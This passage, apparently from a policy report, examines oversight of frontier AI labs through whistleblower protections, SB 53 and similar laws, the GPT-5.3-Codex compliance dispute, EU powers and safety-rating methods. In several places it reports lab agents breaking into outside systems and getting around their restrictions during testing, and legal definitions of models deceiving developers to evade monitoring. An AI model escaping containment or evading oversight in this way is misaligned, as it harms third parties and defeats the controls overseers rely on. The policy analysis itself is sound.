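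Those who speak are also more likely to have worked on safety. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a familiar pattern at technology companies, in which executives gradually lose interest in a team of idealists and some of its members go public. Such people know more about safety failures than most of their colleagues, but they have also just lost an internal dispute, and they may have little to say about problems elsewhere, such as data centre security. Others leave so that they can speak. Miles Brundage, who later led the work on *Frontier AI Auditing*, gave limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving OpenAI, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

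The testimony may still be true, but the number of critics is a poor measure of how bad things are. Specific claims that others can check are much more useful. Warren and Trahan, two members of Congress, recalled in a letter to Altman that Microsoft at first denied the unapproved test of GPT-4 in India, and reversed itself after a former OpenAI employee revealed it. Statements by large groups are also harder for a company to dismiss as the work of a few malcontents. Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*.

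Silence is harder to interpret, because it may come from contentment, fear or a contract. Suppose that 30 per cent of the people who leave a lab have serious safety concerns. If half of these people would speak publicly, and people without concerns say nothing, the chance that a silent leaver is worried is

0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 0.70) ≈ 18 per cent.

Silence is then mildly reassuring. Now suppose that the exit agreement threatens their equity, so that only one worried person in fifty speaks. The chance becomes

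0.294 ÷ (0.294 + 0.70) ≈ 30 per cent,

almost exactly what it was before anyone stayed silent. The figures are invented, but they show why a secret agreement does more damage than one that everyone knows about. Observers who knew of the threat would ignore the silence. Observers who didn't, as was the case with OpenAI until May 2024, would take it as good news and would be wrong.

### The labs' case for confidentiality

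Labs cannot let every employee decide what to publish, because valuable techniques leak easily. Customers and colleagues also have a right to privacy, and staff may argue more honestly in meetings if they don't expect their words to become public. Evaluators benefit from secrecy too, because labs would show METR much less if its staff talked about what they saw. The dismissed researchers ask OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, but even they do not ask for an end to confidentiality.

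These arguments support confidentiality agreements fairly well, but the other terms much less. A non-disparagement clause forbids even criticism that reveals no secrets. Companies defend such clauses as an ordinary part of a settlement, in which a departing employee accepts money and both sides agree to stop fighting. That defence is reasonable when the two sides bargain freely over extra money and the subject is a personal quarrel, but poor when the company threatens to take back pay the employee has already earned and the subject is a danger to the public. Clauses that hide the agreement itself seem unlikely to hinder thieves or rivals.

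If the rules are too vague for staff to tell which conversations with an evaluator are allowed, cautious staff will avoid all of them, including those the lab wants them to have. The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in depended on such conversations.

### What the law protects

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct. California has long barred employers from punishing staff for reporting suspected violations to the authorities. A 2016 federal law also protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation. But much of what might go wrong at a frontier lab is not illegal. The open letter of June 2024 argued that ordinary protections were insufficient because many of the risks were not yet regulated.

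California's SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI, has partly closed this gap since January 2026. It forbids developers to use a contract or policy to stop certain employees from reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but the company need not have broken any law. The same protection covers reports that a developer has violated SB 53. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and tell their directors about the reports every quarter.

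SB 53's new protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out many engineers and all outside contractors. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. An employee may believe that a lab is testing too hastily but be unable to point to a risk of that kind. In 2024, for example, OpenAI's leaders rushed safety tests of GPT-4o to meet a launch date despite staff concerns, according to reporting cited by Grassley and summarised in the Press Herald. OpenAI said it had not cut corners. If it had, it would have been breaking only a voluntary pledge to the White House, and an employee who reported it might not have qualified for protection under a law like SB 53.

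The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further by covering contractors and former employees, protecting reports of security weaknesses that could let someone steal AI technology, and barring contracts that waive these rights. Like SB 53, it would protect reports to the authorities and within the company but would not give staff a general right to go to the press.

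Companies can also promise more than the law requires. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, and in July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was still the only company it graded that had published its full whistleblowing policy. Employees can cite a published policy when they object, but outsiders cannot see how many reports a lab received, what it did about them, or what happened to the people who made them. The two employees who reportedly warned OpenAI's executives about monitoring did what employees are supposed to do under such policies, and the public learned of the warning only after the break-in.

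Most of these protections do not cover evaluators. Under SB 53, a qualifying employee may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. METR is none of these, so the law does not protect an employee who tells it about a danger without the company's permission.

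## Self-reported compliance and the legal power to check it

When a lab releases a model, it usually states that it followed its own safety framework. In the United States, a lab that said this falsely used to risk mainly embarrassment. California's SB 53 now requires large AI developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and the state's attorney general can sue those that don't. But each lab still writes its own framework, judges whether it has complied and reports the result.

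### How a lab reaches a compliance claim

Suppose a lab promises in its framework that, before releasing any model that could substantially help a beginner make a biological weapon, it will add filters that block nearly all dangerous requests. A breach could go unnoticed at every step between that promise and the lab's later claim to have kept it.

Vague wording can make compliance hard to check, because "substantially" and "nearly all" could mean many things. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lists ten subjects that a framework must address. An analysis for the California Assembly noted that the bill set no particular standards for these disclosures and only required developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. It is harder to catch a lab breaking a vague rule than a precise one, so the law gives a lab's lawyers a reason to prefer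 vague rules.

A lab can also change its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It could therefore loosen a rule on the first of the month, release a model on the tenth and publish the new rule on the thirtieth. Readers would then learn of the change, but they could not tell whether the lab made it because the model would have broken the old rule.

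The lab then tests whether the model is dangerous enough for the rule to apply. The tests may be too easy, or even competent staff may fail to draw out everything the model can do. A lab can report that its model fell below the threshold whether it tested well or badly. If that result is wrong, no one may ever ask about the filters, because the rule seems not to apply.

If the rule does apply, the filters have to work wherever people use the model. They might cover the public app but not a business partner's connection, or an engineer might switch them off for a weekend to fix a fault. The lab's logs could show this, but the published report probably wouldn't, and its writer may not know. OpenAI's managers were similarly uninformed before the Hugging Face break-in.

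SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. The exception sensibly protects honest mistakes, but it may also protect a lab that makes more of them because it rarely checks its own work. A court could still decide that the lab's ignorance was unreasonable.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The best-documented dispute over compliance with SB 53 began in early February 2026, about five weeks after the law took effect, when OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the framework, and therefore the law.

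Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the framework required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The company had explained its interpretation of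 that wording in the safety report published with the model.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also said OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release.

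The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. It has not announced an investigation or a penalty since, so outsiders don't know whether officials rejected the complaint, are still working on it or never took it up.

Anyone can read the framework and judge its wording, but the model's autonomy is harder to judge because OpenAI chose the tests and interpreted the results. Outsiders also can't tell when the company settled on its reading of the framework. OpenAI would have a good defence if its Safety Advisory Group had recorded the narrower reading months earlier, but that reading would look like an excuse if someone proposed it in the week of the launch because the safeguards weren't ready. Dated drafts and minutes would probably show which happened.

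OpenAI might not be able to rely on good faith if its interpretation was wrong. SB 53's good-faith exception covers misleading statements, but the law separately penalises a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", and does not mention good faith there. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

The Midas Project could complain only because OpenAI had published the rating and explained why it had not applied the safeguards. If OpenAI had rated the same model just below "high", the group would have had much less evidence to cite. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little, essentially that a company choose its own safety plan, describe it honestly and follow it.

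### What four laws require

New York and Illinois have passed laws modelled largely on California's. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the act's required frameworks and transparency reports are identical to California's, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) reports that the act covers the same models. Its penalties are higher than California's, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*.

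Illinois followed on 6 July with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, with stricter duties for those that pose "systemic risk". Its voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

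| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but January 2028 for frameworks and audits | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Compute threshold | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^25 for the stricter duties |
| Publication | Framework, and a report with each new frontier model | As in California | As in California, plus a redacted audit report | Summary of training data; under the Code, summaries of safety documents where needed to address systemic risk |
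| Confidential filings | Summaries of risk assessments of internal use, normally every three months | Similar to California | As in California | Technical documents on request; under the Code, the full framework and model reports |
| Internal use | Framework must cover it | Framework must cover it | Framework must cover it | Disputed for models not yet on the market |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
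| Redaction | For trade secrets, security, public safety or legal reasons, with an explanation | Similar to California | As in California | Public summaries may omit sensitive details |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year | No annual audit; the Code requires outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
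| Report only, or power to look? | Report only | Report only, though a new office can make further rules | Report, which a private auditor checks | The Commission can demand documents and access to models |

SB 53 has no clause on audits or inspections. California's general law lets the attorney general subpoena documents during an investigation, but officials need a reason to open one, and a lab's published documents may not give them any. New York may go further in time. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* notes that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can adopt regulations as needed to implement the RAISE Act.

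States without such laws have had to rely on older ones. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a coalition of state attorneys general sent the company a letter (Iowa Attorney General, *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). The coalition argued that OpenAI might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Consumer protection law can let an attorney general compel documents, but it is an awkward basis for asking how well a lab isolates its tests.

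The maximum penalties also differ. A company with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion could face an EU fine of up to $600 million, but no more than $1 million for a single violation of California's SB 53. A lab might reasonably worry more about the publicity from a California lawsuit than about the fine.

### What Illinois's auditors will see

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as part of a shift away from relying on companies' own accounts of their compliance, but the first audits aren't due until 2028.

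One version of the Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives auditors access to all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of whatever the lab publishes. The lab may require auditors to read the material on its premises and forbid them to copy it or take notes. The lab pays the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the audit's result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other.

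These terms would let an auditor investigate a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex. The auditor could read the minutes of OpenAI's expert discussions about autonomy and compare them with the published explanation. The audit report must describe any material deviation and assess the lab's internal controls, so the auditor would also have to consider whether the lab had a reliable way to notice its own breaches.

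The audit mainly checks whether the lab complied with the law and its own framework, so a lab with a weak framework could pass easily. Even the state may not see everything the auditor wrote, because the lab sends officials the redacted report. A lab that redacts too much has a good chance of hiding an embarrassing finding from the people who enforce the law, unless the auditor objects or the attorney general sues.

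### Incidents that labs need not report

In California's SB 53, the definition of an incident matters more than the deadline for reporting one. Theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law sets a very high bar for calling a risk catastrophic.

A spy could therefore steal the weights of a lab's best model without the lab having to report it under these provisions. Labs probably didn't have to report the break-ins of summer 2026 under them either, since nobody is known to have been hurt.

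The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents got around their restrictions, but a lawyer could argue that they never deceived anyone, or that the risk of a catastrophe hardly changed. Officials might disagree, but the lab first decides whether to report, and if it doesn't, officials have nothing to review.

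The public learns even less than officials do. California exempts incident reports and summaries of internal-use assessments from its public records law. From January 2027 the state will publish an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. Because the state's AI law covers so few companies, officials may have to leave out most of the useful details to keep readers from identifying the labs.

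This secrecy is reasonable for the same reasons as secrecy about security controls. But SB 53 does not give officials a way to compare the labs' summaries of internal use with the full assessments. A lab may also propose another reasonable schedule instead of reporting every three months.

### Models below the compute threshold

SB 53's duties depend on how much computing power a lab used to train a model. A model counts as a "frontier model" only if its training took more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For example, a model that took 0.7 × 10^26 operations in its original training and another 0.4 × 10^26 in reinforcement learning is covered, because the total is 1.1 × 10^26.

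If the total is only 0.8 × 10^26, the consequences depend on the lab's other models.

- If the lab has trained or begun training another model above the threshold, the lab is still a "frontier developer". But its framework has to cover only its frontier models, so it can leave out the smaller one. It does not have to publish a transparency report when it releases the smaller model, or send the state assessments of its internal use. The law encourages the lab to report serious incidents involving the model but does not require it to.
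- If none of the lab's models is above the threshold and it is not training one, the lab is not a frontier developer. None of these duties apply, however capable its models are and however much money it earns.

The first case may already be common, since Kaplan says most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below the threshold. If Kaplan counts operations as the statute does, SB 53 did not require the system cards that Anthropic published for those models. A more secretive lab could have released equally capable models without publishing anything about their catastrophic risks.

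If a lab released a model without a transparency report, outsiders would struggle to tell whether it was obeying SB 53. The lab may have trained the model efficiently enough to stay below the law's compute threshold, miscounted its compute or broken the law. SB 53 does not require a developer to publish its compute figures or to tell the state that a model fell below the threshold.

The statute also leaves some doubt about which computing power counts toward a model's total. A lab can train a large model, use it to produce training data, and then train a smaller model on that data. The definition does not mention the computing power used to train the large model. If officials don't count it toward the smaller model's total, the lab could keep the large model for internal use and sell only the smaller one, which would need no transparency report. The framework and the confidential summaries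 would still have to cover the large model.

In 2025 there were reasonable arguments for basing thresholds on compute. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) reports expert advice that compute thresholds might be the most attractive option for policymakers. The experts warned that thresholds based on a developer's characteristics, such as its number of employees, could miss important companies. A lab can also estimate a model's compute before training begins, but it can't learn what the model can do until afterwards.

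As training becomes more efficient, equally capable models can fall below the law's compute threshold. Suppose better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of capability each year. If a model took 1.6 × 10^26 operations to train one year, an equally capable model would take 0.8 × 10^26 the next, and the law would not cover it even though it would be just as dangerous. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether outsiders could verify that the law covers a company, but only the legislature can change the threshold.

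The EU's approach is less vulnerable to this problem. It presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and a model trained with 0.8 × 10^26 operations uses eight times that amount. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on other characteristics, such as its capabilities or number of users.

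### What the European Commission can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Its AI Office can require a developer to hand over documents and other information. If these aren't enough to judge compliance, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through an API or by other technical means, including source code.

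If the Commission finds a serious problem, it can require the developer to fix the problem, restrict the model's availability in Europe or withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine a developer for breaking the rules, giving misleading information or refusing access. A lab that says it tested a model properly therefore has to consider that officials may ask for the results and repeat some of the tests.

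The EU AI Act's provisions on general-purpose models describe information requests and model evaluations, but not searches of a company's offices, which the Commission can carry out in competition cases. Officials still need to know what to ask for, and they can evaluate only the models they know about.

The first big test of these powers may come soon. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December, following the break-ins that both had disclosed. By mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026).

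Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover such tests. The Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before the developer puts it on the market. If they are right, a lab that breaks into another company while testing an unreleased model may have violated laws on hacking or data protection, but not the AI Act.

That reading has some support in the text, and the exclusion is sensible, since lawmakers did not want researchers to face product rules every time they tried out an experimental model. But the act also requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may come from *developing* them, which would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The exclusion also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, though the labs could reply that they never intended such testing and that the agents reached the real world by accident.

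The argument also depends on whether the model involved had been released. Freedman and Hadfield point out that the attack on Hugging Face involved both a model OpenAI had already released and one it was still testing. An exemption for work before release doesn't fit the released model well. If the Commission accepts the exemption for the unreleased model, its strongest powers will begin only when a model goes on sale, and a lab could largely avoid them by keeping its most capable model for itself.

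### The case for "trust but verify"

The main defence of California's approach is that nobody yet knows enough to write detailed rules. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a November report led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes a dilemma in which governments may lock in policies that don't work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence governments need. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the law leaves them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies verify what the companies say.

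The phrase comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), whose principles helped shape SB 53. Others have reached similar conclusions. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. A rule written in 2024 about how to test chatbots, for example, might have been of little use for testing agents that leave each other messages on a wiki.

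The argument holds for trust, but SB 53 provides much less for verification. Officials can read what companies send them and sue over breaches they discover, but the law does not provide for routine examinations of labs. An earlier version of the bill would have required audits starting in 2030, but lawmakers dropped that requirement.

The Carnegie report acknowledges that further policy should follow SB 53. It says California needs more capable organisations to evaluate AI, better reporting of serious incidents to the government, and a response to AI systems that fully automate AI research. It also says California still has to decide matters such as which companies to cover and how detailed their frameworks should be.

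The report discloses that some of its contributors have since moved to organisations with a direct interest in these choices. One member of the writing group is now at Anthropic, another is at the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves don't make the report's argument wrong, but they illustrate how few people know this subject well without working for an organisation it affects.

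California has begun to address some of the gaps with two new laws, described in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme in which the state approves independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, starting in 2029. Neither law requires a lab to hire a verifier or an auditor. If a verified lab is later sued over harm from its AI, a court can take the verification into account, which may help the lab.

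On 18 November 2026 the state published recommendations that would go much further, but the legislature has not passed them. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would set minimum standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use. They would also expand incident reporting and let officials order a lab to shut down a model in an emergency. A year earlier, ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) had criticised the law for lacking an emergency response.

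DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that an executive order from President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". It says the California and New York laws could be prime targets.

### The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill with lead sponsors Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would replace much of this state legislation with a national system. It would require two kinds of outside checking.

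Large frontier developers would need an annual audit of whether they had followed their own frameworks, much as in Illinois. "Very large" developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years, would also have to let a licensed verification organisation assess whether their precautions were good enough. This second check could identify a lab that follows a weak framework, which an Illinois audit might miss.

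To decide whether precautions are good enough, a verifier would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This test is reasonable in principle but very hard to apply, because two verifiers could estimate very different probabilities and neither could easily prove the other wrong. For example, if one verifier puts the chance of a model causing a million deaths at one in a million, the expected loss is one death. If another puts it at one in a thousand, the expected loss is a thousand deaths.

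An official in the Department of Commerce would license the verifiers after checking their methods and their independence from the AI industry. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to lack acceptable safeguards. It could defend itself by showing that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the lab failed to carry out.

Fathom, an advocacy group for this kind of verification, argues that competing verifiers could improve their methods as the science advances. Freedman and Hadfield expect independent verification to help insurers too, because insurers now have no trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic risks. Freedman runs Fathom, and Hadfield was one of the experts who advised on California's November recommendations.

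Competition could also make verifiers more lenient if labs can choose among them. The threat of losing a licence is meant to prevent this, but catastrophes are rare, so a careless verifier might work for years before anything exposed its mistakes. The regulator would probably have to recheck some assessments itself.

The bill improves on the state laws' definition of a critical incident. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights would count even if nobody was hurt, and so would any loss of control over the model. This definition would have made the break-ins of 2026 much harder to leave out.

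But it also keeps a threshold of 10^26 operations, which the regulator could only raise. Raising it would be useful if ordinary models came to need more computing power, but the regulator could not lower it to cover capable models that need less. A lab with billions of dollars in revenue could spend enough to count as very large and still escape the law if it never trained a model above the threshold.

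The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting, according to BillTrack50's summary. Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, prefers uniform standards to a "fifty-state patchwork", according to Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. Labs would have one set of rules, but states could no longer experiment as Illinois did with audits.

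LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to committee on 23 July 2026 and lists it as pending there. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If the bill has not become law by then, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

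## How raters score what they cannot see

Few people read a lab's safety framework, let alone compare it with the law, but many see the grades that outside raters give. Every rater finds that some companies publish nothing about some of the practices it scores. How the rater scores those gaps can decide which company ranks first.

### The AI Safety Index

One of the broadest ratings is the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute updates about twice a year. The Summer 2026 edition grades Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai.

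The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators, such as benchmark results, bug bounties and whistleblowing policies. The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Most of the evidence was public. On 20 April the institute also sent the companies a survey on matters they seldom publish, including external testing and internal use. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it, and the institute published their answers. xAI, which had answered the previous survey, did not reply.

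Seven outside experts then graded the companies. Each expert covered the domains closest to their own field, gave each company one letter grade per domain, and decided how much each indicator mattered. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then averaged the six results. It keeps the individual grades confidential.

Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale from 0 to 4.3, followed by OpenAI with 2.28, Google DeepMind with 2.01 and Meta with 1.32. Mistral came last with 0.33. The letter grades suggest sharper differences than the numbers support. OpenAI's 2.28 is a C in the report's table and a C+ in its text.

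The institute acknowledges that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice, because companies control most of the evidence. It cannot check their claims independently and must assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation given the stakes. It does not grade how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely publish enough about it. It looks instead at how they assess their models' cybersecurity risks, but a lab could measure its models' hacking skills well and still protect the weights poorly.

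The break-ins of 2026 show how much the reviewers could miss. By the time they received their evidence on 3 June, models from Anthropic and Google had broken into outside systems, and OpenAI's agents had reached the internet. None of this was public, so the reviewers graded the three top companies without knowing about it, and the institute named OpenAI the leader in risk assessment. More honest survey answers would not have helped in Anthropic's case, because the company did not yet know about its incidents.

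The index can also make candour look unwise. OpenAI was the only company to explain how its external testing related to internal use, and it admitted that outsiders finished testing only after a period of broad internal use. The institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use earlier. That is good advice, but companies that said nothing about their timing did not receive it, even though they may do the same thing.

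Mistral had a different complaint, telling Axios for *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the index penalises companies that let anyone download their model weights. The complaint is fair for some indicators, since Mistral's customers can add their own safeguards and outsiders can study the model directly. But outsiders can't learn from a downloaded model how its developer treats whistleblowers or who can stop a release, and Mistral did not answer the survey that asked about such things.

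### What a zero means elsewhere

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, is stricter and gives a company 0 per cent on any criterion its framework does not mention. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used this rule to score twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Totals ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

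The researchers read only the frameworks, so a practice that a lab describes in a system card can still score zero. An earlier edition had counted all public documents. SaferAI narrowed the evidence because a research paper may describe an experiment that the company has since dropped, and because large companies publish more of everything. This choice makes a zero harder to interpret. For example, seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, but some of them may have internal auditors check safety work without mentioning it in their frameworks.

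Stelling and colleagues reply that companies ought to document these practices publicly, so a framework that omits them describes inadequate risk management. That standard is fair for judging a document, but they concede that it can mislead about the company, since it underrates a lab with strong practices and sparse paperwork and overrates one that breaks detailed promises. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a system card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing test results. Without independent audits, the researchers write, outsiders cannot tell the two kinds of lab apart.

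Scoring text also gives companies an incentive to improve the text. SaferAI calculates that a company could score 51 per cent, nearly three times the median, by adopting the best provision that any of the twelve companies has on each criterion. The researchers cite this as proof that better frameworks are feasible. But a company could copy much of the wording without changing what its staff do, and its score would rise just as much. California's law now discourages large developers from doing this by requiring them to comply with whatever they publish.

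Scoring undisclosed information as zero is most defensible when disclosure is what a rater wants to measure. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, scores 13 companies on 100 items of information they could make public. The average in December 2025 was 41, down 17 points from the year before, although part of the drop may reflect tougher indicators. Amazon, Google and OpenAI were among six companies that earned no points for basic information about their models, such as size. IBM's score of 95 is good evidence of how much it publishes, but not of how carefully it tests or guards its models.

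A zero can mean that the researchers did not find the right page. They ask companies to report their own disclosures, but the share that agreed fell from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025. For six companies, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, the researchers gathered the information themselves and used an AI agent to look for anything they had missed.

AI Lab Watch (2025), a scorecard that Zach Stein-Perlman maintained until September 2025, gave companies credit for safety measures that public information supported. One category, worth 12 per cent of the total, was preparation for extreme security, roughly SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels. Google DeepMind scored 5 per cent, Anthropic 3 per cent and the other five companies zero. Those scores may be roughly accurate, because SL5 is so hard to reach. But two labs might both score zero even if one could stop a crime syndicate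 and the other could barely stop an amateur.

In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman described the scorecard mainly as a collection of information and admitted not feeling great about the numbers, but still thought they were much better than nothing.

Raters who use different rules rank the same labs differently. SaferAI gave Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20, while AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5 per cent and Google DeepMind 21. Stelling and colleagues attribute such differences to their narrow focus on commitments. Meta's framework described threats and monitoring in more detail, while Google DeepMind's relied on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Raters who also counted research and system cards scored Google DeepMind higher.

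Anthropic came first in all three ratings, but the raters share material, so agreement between their rankings is weaker evidence than it would be if they had investigated separately. The Future of Life Institute takes its indicators for safety frameworks, and much of the evidence, from SaferAI. In another domain, it uses AI Lab Watch's list of safety research.

### The study of the White House commitments

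In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to protect unreleased model weights. Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked what the 16 companies had done about all eight commitments.

The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, as of 31 December 2024, showed that it had complied. Leaks and press reports did not count. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on about 76 per cent and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors.

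The security commitment had three indicators: whether the company keeps weights in a secure environment, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff who need it. According to the abstract, companies averaged 17 per cent on these, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. But the paper's table gives an average of 22.9 per cent and shows 10 zeros.

The whole discrepancy comes from Palantir, a data analysis company that, as far as the researchers knew, did not develop frontier models. The table gives it full marks by default, on the grounds that the commitment did not really apply. The other 15 companies earned 8 of their 45 possible points, so the average depends on what one does with Palantir:

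- With zero for Palantir, it is 8 ÷ 48, or 16.7 per cent, which matches the abstract.
- With full marks, it is 11 ÷ 48, or 22.9 per cent, which matches the table.
- Without Palantir, it is 8 ÷ 45, or 17.8 per cent.

Leaving Palantir out seems most sensible, since it has no frontier weights to guard and so provides no evidence of good or bad security. The same kind of default had a larger effect on the commitment to label AI-generated sound and images. Companies averaged 92 per cent, partly because those that make no such content got full marks. The eight that do make it averaged 84 per cent.

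Scores on weight security are low under any of these rules, but a low score does not show that a company broke its commitment. Wang and colleagues explain that they gave a zero when their search did not find sufficient public evidence. The companies had promised to protect their weights but had not promised to publish how, and only one of the eight commitments was about publication.

Anthropic, for example, lost the point for limiting access because its policy described tools for managing access without specifying that they restricted access to model weights. In May 2025, after the study's cut-off date, Anthropic published its rule that a second person must approve access to the weights. A repeat of the study might therefore raise Anthropic's score from two points to three, even if the rule was already in force during the original study.

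Wang and colleagues accept that full openness about security could weaken it. But they point out that at least one company had met each of the three indicators, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

### Five ways to fill a gap

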